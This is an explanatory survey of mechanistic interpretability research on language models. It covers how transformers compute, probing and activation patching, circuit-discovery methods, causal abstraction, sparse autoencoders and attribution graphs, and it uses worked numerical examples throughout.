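# The approximate algorithms that language models run: what reverse-engineering studies have found and how far the findings reach

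## What does it mean to say that a language model runs an algorithm?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the predictions are good. Developers design this procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the finished model adds two numbers or completes a rhyme, and they almost never know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover the steps from the model's parameters and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

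*Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. By this definition, every language model runs an algorithm, because running a model means working through a fixed list of multiplications, additions and a few other operations. That list is an exact algorithm for everything the model does, but it is far too long for anyone to learn much from. Researchers are interested in the claim that a much shorter procedure, in terms a person can follow (add the units, carry the one), describes what the long list accomplishes on some family of inputs.

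### From a prompt to the next token

Transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the prompt "36 + 59 =" might split into four tokens, one for each number and symbol. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has hundreds of entries per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

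Each layer first applies its attention heads, which move information between positions. At the "=" position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector from the stream at that position and at each earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average another set of vectors, called values. It then transforms the average and adds the result to the residual stream at "=". Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads from and what it copies can be separated and studied one at a time.

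The layer then applies its MLP to each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector at that position and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). It then multiplies its own output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. An MLP can therefore combine 36 with 59 only after attention heads have brought information about both to the same position.

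Write h for the residual stream before a layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. The vector at the end is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that any head or MLP has added along the way. A last matrix converts the final vector at "=" into a logit, or score, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because everything before the softmax is a sum, a researcher can calculate how far each component directly raised or lowered the logit for "95". The calculation misses indirect effects, where a later layer reacts to what an earlier one added.

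One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass has the same number of sequential steps for an easy question as for a hard one. A computation that needs more steps has to continue over several forward passes, with later passes using the text that the model wrote in earlier ones.

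Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone. The best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would therefore give the same answer to every sum that ends in "=".

### Features, circuits and superposition

Current attempts to work out the algorithms inside trained networks grew out of research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework extended this work to transformers, starting with models of at most two layers and no MLPs, because the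 group had had much less success in understanding MLPs. The stated aim of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the series in which the framework appeared, is to turn transformer language models into computer programs that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this ambition back to researchers who in the 1990s extracted finite state automata, simple machines that step between a limited number of states, from an earlier type of network.

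A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation so far, that the model represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers computed inside the network on a given input). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples of features for the token "dog". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. The second condition excludes information that the network carries but never uses.

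A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given task. Olah and colleagues built their circuits from features and the weights between them, while many studies of language models use whole attention heads and MLPs. Some circuits are meant to reproduce a capability across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how features led to the answer on one prompt and may not hold for other prompts.

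Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. Olah and colleagues met it in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron that detects cars (wheels below, windows above) and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then try to restore the list:

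h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In a small example with three features, two dimensions, and b equal to zero, W can assign the features to three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then Wᵀh is (1, −½, −½), ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and the network restores the list exactly. If the first two features are active together, both with value 1, then Wᵀh is (½, ½, −1) and each comes back at half strength. Sharing dimensions therefore reduces accuracy when features are active together, so it works well if this is rare.

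Superposition remains unproven in large language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) is still developing the theoretical basis, using tools from signal processing. Researchers still disagree about whether to divide the computation into neurons, features or something else.

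### Function, algorithm and implementation

Identifying a circuit in a language model does not by itself identify the algorithm the model runs. In 1982 the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which any system that processes information can be described. The computational level specifies the function the system computes, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that take it from input to output, and the implementation level covers the physical or software parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places circuits, and the techniques for finding them, at the implementation level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also locates the strength of mechanistic work there, but adds that such work can in principle reach the algorithmic level, where it overlaps with studies of behaviour. For example, a list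 of the attention heads that matter for addition describes an algorithm only once someone can also say what each head passes on and why those steps produce the sum.

The scheme can also mislead readers who forget which system it describes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier work in machine learning applied the scheme to the learning process, so "the algorithm" meant the training method. Here it means the procedure that the trained model carries out on a prompt.

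Two-digit addition shows why the middle level needs its own evidence. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. One machine looks up each answer in a stored table. Another adds the units, writes down the last digit, carries a one if needed and adds the tens. Both compute the same function on two-digit sums, so testing their answers to those sums cannot distinguish them. The carry procedure can be applied to one more column to get 136 + 259 = 395, but the table has no entry for that sum. If a tester tries only 1,000 of the two-digit pairs, even a table that holds just those 1,000 answers gets a perfect score, though it fails on any other two-digit pair.

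The machines also differ in how they compute the answer. When adding 36 and 59, the carry procedure produces an intermediate result, the carried 1. Changing that 1 to a 0 partway through would change the answer from 95 to 85. The table has no intermediate result to change. Interventions like this are the field's main tool for distinguishing algorithms that produce the same outputs.

The contrast between memory and method is less sharp in practice, because the carry procedure itself relies on a small memorized table of the 100 sums of two single digits. A model may also use an algorithm that people don't learn at school. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A person might use carries for this task, but the transformer had learned a strategy based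 on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Three senses of "approximate"

Descriptions of the algorithms in language models nearly always carry the qualifier "approximate", which covers three different shortfalls.

The first concerns accuracy. The model gets most sums right, including 36 + 59 = 95, but misses some others. Its accuracy depends on the model and the task, and is separate from how well anyone understands the model. A network that always dropped the carry would answer 85, but a researcher who had worked that out could describe its method perfectly.

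Second, the proposed algorithm matches the model on some inputs but not on others. A carry procedure might predict a model's answers, including its errors, for two-digit sums written in digits, but fail for longer numbers or numbers written as words. A claim that a model runs a particular algorithm is therefore incomplete without the set of inputs on which someone checked it.

The third concerns completeness. Even on inputs where the description predicts the output, it leaves part of the model's internal activity unexplained. That activity may be noise or belong to other tasks, but it may also be a second mechanism that contributes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues count this among the main limits of the field, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others.

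Even a very thorough early study left gaps in scope and completeness. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including a reimplementation with all the weights set by hand that behaved much like the original. The scope of their finding was limited because they could not rule out rare inputs of another kind that make the neurons fire. Their account was also incomplete, since they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

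### Small networks and pretrained models

Researchers study both small networks trained from scratch on a single task, such as modular addition, and language models, which learn addition as a by-product of predicting text. With a small network, they know the correct answer to every input, can often test every possible input, and can examine most of the parameters because there are few of them. Such a study can come close to explaining the network completely. It can also show that ordinary training can produce a given algorithm, but not that a language model uses the same algorithm.

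Whether the result carries over to other models depends on universality, the third claim Olah and colleagues made in 2020. Rai and colleagues explain that if features and circuits recur across models, findings from toy models transfer to large ones; otherwise, each model and task needs its own investigation. Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality, from a few low-level features in image classifiers.

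The other object is a pretrained language model. These findings concern the kind of system people use, but they cover only a small part of it. The same heads and neurons serve many tasks, the number of possible prompts is unlimited, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Some of the models studied are also much smaller than large language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues took apart models with at most two layers, while GPT-3, the large model they used for comparison, has 96.

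### Starting from a hypothesis

In a 2025 position paper, Eberle and colleagues object that researchers collect low-level circuits, often without a clear hypothesis, and end up with fragments that no theory connects. They consider this a bigger obstacle than size. In their alternative, AlgEval, researchers start from candidate algorithms, break them into primitives (simple reusable operations, such as retrieving a stored item), and then look inside the model for those primitives and the way they combine.

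Stating a hypothesis in advance has an advantage over explaining a circuit afterwards, because the hypothesis can fail. But this approach works only if the right algorithm is among the candidates. Nobody would have listed the Fourier strategy for modular addition before seeing it, so some bottom-up searching seems unavoidable.

In their own case study, they gave Llama-3.1, an open language model from Meta, a description of rooms connected in a small tree and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a goal room. They tested whether the model used either of two textbook search methods: breadth-first search, which checks all nearby rooms before going further, or depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. For each layer of the 8-billion-parameter version, they treated the two rooms with the most similar internal representations as that layer's step. They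 then compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either method could have visited the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence and 24% matched depth-first search, even though the comparison allowed gaps between matching layers. The 70-billion-parameter version matched neither method closely.

In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, however, the final token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one, while in three layers the reverse held. Eberle and colleagues suggest that the model gradually directs attention towards the goal rather than searching exhaustively. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one simple kind of tree, and both measurements observe the model without intervening on it. The negative result also assumes that each layer performs one search step. A model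 that searched would still fail the test if it followed several connections within a single layer, or if it tracked its search in a form that similarity between rooms does not reflect.

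## How do researchers test which parts of a model carry out a computation?

Researchers can look for an algorithm by checking whether the model's activations contain its intermediate results. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. For example, to test whether a model represents the carry in a sum, they run the model on many sums, save the activation vector h at one layer and position, and fit a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts whether there is a carry. If the probe also works on new sums, h contains information about the carry.

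A flexible probe may compute a property itself rather than read it from the model's activations, or it may pick up something that correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the same activations with random labels. If the second probe does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility more than what the model represents.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the model's own final matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token, so a researcher can watch "Paris" rise through the ranking from layer to layer. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Rai and colleagues report that this assumption fails for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, where the top token in many early layers is often just the input token.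 The tuned lens fits a linear correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to miss intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses the average effect that small changes in a layer's activations have on the model's final-layer vectors. According to Barez and colleagues, it gives its clearest results in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

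A probe or a logit lens can find information that the model never uses. For example, a probe on the vector at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower is in" might recover the number of words in the prompt, but that wouldn't show that the model uses the word count to predict "Paris". Later layers may not use that part of the vector.

Amnesic probing goes one step further by removing the information. If the probe reads a property along the direction w, the researcher subtracts that direction from the activation,

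h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model continue from h̃. A drop in performance suggests that the model was using what the probe had found, although the subtraction may also have damaged something else that lay along w. If performance stays the same, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt. Researchers first run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the word "in", with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If "Paris"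 becomes more likely than it was in the unpatched corrupted run, the head's output carried information that later layers use to choose the city.

The usual score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To compare heads and prompts, researchers normalise it:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this one head closes three quarters of the gap. The effect can fall below 0 or above 1, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. Rai and colleagues prefer the logit difference to the logit of "Paris" alone because it cancels out the effect of a component that raises all city names equally. They also warn that using probabilities can hide components that lower the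 right answer's logit.

The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. The answer to both prompts is a place, so a head that detects that a place is needed produces the same output in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, even if the model cannot answer without it. To find that head, researchers would need a corrupted prompt that calls for something else, such as "The Eiffel Tower is made of".

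Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Researchers call this noising, and the version above denoising. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, M for the patched components and Y for the score:

noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

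Noising measures how much of the behaviour the model loses without M, and denoising measures how much of it M alone restores. The two tests can give opposite results. If two heads both deliver "Paris" and either is enough, noising one has no effect, while denoising one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one destroys the answer, while denoising one has no effect. Noising is also harder to interpret when other components compensate for the missing one.

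### What to put in place of an activation

Noising a component without a matched second prompt is usually called ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, so the component adds nothing to the residual stream. This can exaggerate the component's importance. For example, a head might add the same vector on every prompt. That vector carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained with it present and may fail without it.

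Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across prompts and removes what is specific to the current one. However, the model may never produce this average itself. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre. If a model represented last digits this way, the average would not correspond to any digit.

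Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt from the same distribution. The replacement is realistic, but it carries the wrong information instead of none. Suppose a head adds 2 to the Paris-minus-Rome difference on the Eiffel Tower prompt, subtracts 2 on the Colosseum prompt, and adds nothing on average over many landmarks. If we count only the head's direct contribution, mean ablation lowers the difference on the Eiffel Tower prompt by 2 because it removes the head's support for "Paris". Resampling from the Colosseum prompt lowers it by 4 because it also adds support for "Rome".

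### From parts to connections

Patching a head or MLP changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching isolates one connection by replacing that output only in the input to a chosen later component. If an MLP at "Tower" appears to supply the city and a later head appears to copy it to the end of the prompt, patching the path between them tests whether the head gets the city from that MLP.

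The number of possible connections, or edges, makes this impractical by hand. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which most of these methods started, has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, but it has about 32,500 edges. That total follows from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a circuit of 1,158 edges in the model, or 3.56% of all its edges.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time, and deletes the edge if the score changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. In a comparison in *MechRL* (2026), ACDC found the smallest circuit that met the accuracy target on nine of ten behaviours, but it needed several thousand to nearly 20,000 forward passes per behaviour. The result depends on the threshold and on the order in which it tests the edges.

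Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. If M is the score and h an activation, the effect of patching is approximately

(h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂M/∂h.

One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives ∂M/∂h for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to edges. For each pair of prompts, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

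The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be far off when the output doesn't. For example, suppose the score is M = min(h, 2), where the activation h is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 2, but the estimate is 0 using the slope at the clean end, which is 0, and 5 using the slope at the corrupted end, which is 1. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In this example, the slope is 1 for two fifths of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is correct. EAP-IG still scores edges one by one, so it can miss effects that appear only when several edges change together.

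Learned masks search for the whole circuit at once. Edge Pruning gives each edge a number α between 0 and 1 and mixes what the edge transmits:

transmitted value = α · (normal value) + (1 − α) · (corrupted value)

Gradient descent then adjusts all the α's to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's output intact. The model's own parameters stay fixed. This method has worked on a model as large as CodeLlama-13B. However, it requires a training run for each task, and the result can vary with the random seed and the training settings.

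DiscoGP, another mask method, switches edges off by setting them to zero. Chen and colleagues explain that circuits found with corrupted values usually fail when they have to run alone, since the replaced activations still carry much of the original information. DiscoGP minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_completeness.

The first term penalises errors by the subgraph, the second penalises its size, and the third penalises any success at the task by the rest of the model. The main drawback is memory use. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports that it grows with the fourth power of the model's depth, so even a one-billion-parameter Llama model did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

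Masks on components need far less memory than masks on edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a method that masks parts of GPT-2 small, from whole blocks to single neurons, using 55,465 added trainable parameters. Edge Pruning used roughly five times as much memory as this method, and DiscoGP nearly three times as much. EAP was the fastest but used more than ten times as much, because it loaded the whole dataset as a single batch.

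Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner in 2026 to handle larger models and detect effects that single-component scores miss. The method gives every attention head a trainable score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring those with high scores. It patches all the heads in a set together and raises the scores of heads whose sets do the most damage. The sets start large and shrink, so training first finds groups that matter together and then separates their members. The number of runs does not depend on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head separately. On the smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than separate patching. The main experiments left out the MLPs.

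CircuitLasso needs even less computation because it doesn't intervene on the model at all. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) save a model's activations on many inputs and use sparse linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of a few earlier components. They applied the method to models of up to nine billion parameters, and on a benchmark its circuits were about as accurate as those of EAP-IG. They claim to recover only a skeleton of dependencies, not causal effects. Two components' activations can rise and fall together because both components read from a third that the regression leaves out, so the method, like probes, can find a correlation where there is no causal link.

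Most of this work still uses small models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms, but its developers tested seven of them only on a single task with GPT-2.

### From "this part matters" to "this part computes the carry"

A patching effect of 0.75 shows that a head matters for choosing between Paris and Rome, but not whether the head holds the country, the city or the finished answer. To find out, researchers need to hypothesize an algorithm and predict what the model will output after a swap.

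Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction for this purpose. Let A be a proposed algorithm with an intermediate variable V, and let H be a location in the network N that supposedly holds V. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. An interchange intervention runs the network on b but sets H to the value it takes on s. The same swap in the algorithm sets V to its value on s. If H really plays the role of V, then for every pair of inputs

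N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)).

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the intervention. In practice it is below 100%, so the algorithm describes the network only approximately.

For example, suppose that a model adds three numbers, and that the hypothesis says it first adds the first two and stores the result at H. The base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7. After the swap, the algorithm uses 6 from the source and 4 from the base, so the network should answer 10. Other contents of H would lead to other answers:

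| What H holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| only the first number | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| only the second number | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| the final answer | 13 |
| nothing that the model uses | 9 |

An ordinary patching experiment that recorded only whether the answer changed would count 10, 12, 7 and 13 as the same result. As a further check, researchers can use a source such as 1 + 4 + 7, whose first two numbers also add up to 5. The answer should stay at 9 if the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, but change to 8 if it holds only the first.

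Causal scrubbing, a method from Lawrence Chan and colleagues, tests a whole hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that should leave the model performing about as well as before if the hypothesis is right. As Rai and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes down the model's computational graph, a second graph for the hypothesis, and a mapping between the two. In the addition example, a program would replace the activation at H with its value on a random sum whose first two numbers also add up to 5. It would also replace every component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on any random sum. Replacing H alone would prove little, because a location that does nothing would also pass. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant components at the same time would break the real mechanism if it were elsewhere, and the model's performance would drop.

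These tests assume that the researcher knows where to look. A variable may not occupy a whole head or neuron, especially if features share neurons as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from Geiger and colleagues, looks for a set of directions and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

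h_new = h(b) + U Uᵀ (h(s) − h(b)).

Gradient descent adjusts U until the network's answers after a swap match those of the algorithm, and researchers then test U on new pairs.

A made-up example with two neurons shows why DAS can succeed where swapping neurons fails. Suppose the network represents the sum of the first two numbers as the total activation of both neurons, and uses the difference between them for something else. The base activation is (4, 1), a total of 5, and the source activation is (2, 4), a total of 6. Swapping only the first neuron gives (2, 1), a total of 3, and swapping only the second gives (4, 4), a total of 8. Swapping both gives the right total of 6 but also changes the difference from 3 to −2. DAS can learn the direction (1, 1)/√2 and swap only the component along it, which gives (4.5, 1.5). The total is then 6 and the difference is still 3.

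The freedom to search for directions is also a weakness, because distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises the same agreement between the network and the proposed algorithm that researchers later report as evidence. With a flexible enough mapping between the two, even a randomly initialised network can pass the test.

### Testing a circuit

Researchers commonly judge a finished circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this as

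faithfulness = (circuit only − everything patched) / (full model − everything patched).

Suppose the full model scores 4, the model with everything patched scores −2, and the circuit alone scores 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is then 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. The threshold for accepting a circuit is a matter of convention. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, while *MechRL* uses 90%. An average can also hide failures. A circuit that scores 0.2 on one prompt and 1.6 on another has a mean faithfulness of 0.9 but doesn't match the full model on either.

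*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as complete if it includes all the pathways that the model uses for the task. Suppose again that heads A and B can each deliver "Paris". A circuit that contains only A is faithful but not complete. If A is removed, the circuit can't produce the answer, but the full model still can, through B. A strict test would remove every possible group of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the model and check that the two still behave alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so researchers test a sample or use simpler checks.

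One such check is to remove the whole circuit and test the rest of the model. When Chen and colleagues removed their 1,158-edge circuit, GPT-2 small chose the correct name from two options 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The circuit passed this check, but so did a second circuit that shared very few edges with it.

A minimal circuit contains no unnecessary parts. Deleting each part must make a difference, either in the full circuit or after some set of other parts has been deleted. Testing parts only in the full circuit can miss necessary ones. If parts A and B can each do the other's job, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might discard both, because deleting B has an effect only once A is gone.

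Papers do not use these terms consistently. Barez and colleagues call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and they use completeness to mean the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

None of the three tests checks whether a circuit is specific to its task. Removing a head that every task needs will ruin addition, even though the head is not specific to addition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much removing a circuit damages its own task and subtract the average damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, circuits found by a version of EAP-IG matched those from the strongest methods on damage to the target task in four of five cases. But for three tasks,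 removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more than its own, because many of the same heads appeared in the circuits for different tasks.

The choice of test also favours some search methods over others. The parts that can sustain a behaviour on their own are not always the parts whose removal stops it, and methods differ in which they are trained to find. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask to preserve the model's behaviour while everything outside the circuit is patched, which is close to the definition of faithfulness. JuntaLearner trains on the damage done by patching the circuit itself. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, Arora and colleagues' method did better than JuntaLearner's standard settings on faithfulness in eight, but worse on removal damage in twelve.

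## Into what units should the computation be divided?

Researchers must decide what counts as a part before they can search for a circuit, and this choice affects which algorithms they can find. In the earlier example, the model stores a sum as the total activation of two neurons. An analyst who works with that total can identify "add the two numbers" as a step, but one who examines each neuron separately sees two values that each mix the sum with something else, and may conclude that the model has no such step.

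Neurons are the obvious units for an MLP, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2022 that this makes features more likely to align with single neurons, while superposition makes them less likely to. The residual stream has no such units. Rotating every vector in it would not change the model's outputs if all the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match.

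The alternatives to neurons are features that a second network learns from the model's activations, curved shapes that span several directions, and pieces of the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, learned features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations of neurons as descriptions at different scales, which need not exclude each other. That seems right in principle, but in practice each choice has its own errors.

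### Learning features from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f has many more entries than x. Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. If the columns have length 1, training minimises

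L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The squared term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many features at once. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

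The penalty that makes features sparse also distorts them. If x consists of one feature with strength s, the autoencoder minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks every feature and removes the weakest altogether. Variants that keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero avoid this shrinkage.

Merging is harder to avoid. Suppose the model represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Using both features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ, but a single "red triangle" feature along the diagonal incurs only about 1.41λ. If the two often occur together, training may favour the merged feature even though the model computes with them separately. The learned features therefore partly reflect the autoencoder's training objective.

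The autoencoder also fails to restore part of x, and that part evidently matters to the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Shapes that take up several directions

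A single direction can represent how strongly something is present, but some properties have a richer structure. For example, language models can place numbers on circles. If a model arranged the ten last digits around a circle, an autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each digit. The ten features' labels would all be correct, but a list of them would not show that 9 lies next to 0, and an analyst with only that list could not describe addition as a rotation.

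The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, featuring Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to recover such structure without labels. In a vision model, the concept of a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. As a wolf walks, the activity in the recovered subspace moves in step with it. A subspace like this captures more than a single feature, but it is harder to name, and researchers have to decide how many dimensions belong together. Balsam expects that no single tool will work best everywhere, and he would use subspaces for the residual stream, neurons for the MLPs and pieces of the weights for attention.

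### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It reads the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out:

L = ‖MLP(x) − W_dec f‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, with f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

(leaving out the output offset). This makes connections easy to calculate. Within one token position, the direct influence of feature i in one layer on feature j in a later layer depends on the dot product of i's output direction and j's input direction, which is the same on every prompt apart from rescaling. With two SAEs on either side of an MLP, one feature influences another through all the neurons, and the influence changes with the input.

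Models often carry the same information through many layers, so ordinary transcoders learn many near-copies of one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the prediction is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) f_k,

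and training minimises the squared errors of all layers together plus a sparsity penalty. The result is shorter chains of features. The risk is that the transcoder jumps straight to a result which the original model builds up in several steps.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's error (MLP(x) minus the transcoder's prediction) back in at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns, the weights with which each head averages over earlier tokens, at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

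With attention and rescaling frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. An attribution graph has these as its nodes, along with the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w adds up all the direct paths between the two. In an invented example, an "Eiffel Tower" feature has activation 3 at the word "Tower". A head at the next word, "is", gives that position an attention weight of 0.8, and the product of the directions involved is 0.5. The edge to a "Paris" feature at "is" is then 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2. If other features contribute 0.5 and the errors 0.3, the total input is 2.0. Software then removes weak nodes and edges, because the full graph is too large to read.

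Both corrections leave gaps. An error node influences later parts of the graph but has no inputs, so the 15% of the input to "Paris" that comes from one in the example can't be interpreted or traced further back. Freezing the attention pattern leaves out why the head attended to "Tower". The edge would shrink from 1.2 to 0.15 if the attention weight were 0.1 instead of 0.8, but the graph doesn't explain why the weight is 0.8. This matters most for tasks such as copying, which depend mainly on finding the right earlier token. Anthropic researchers published an extension in July 2025 that breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features.

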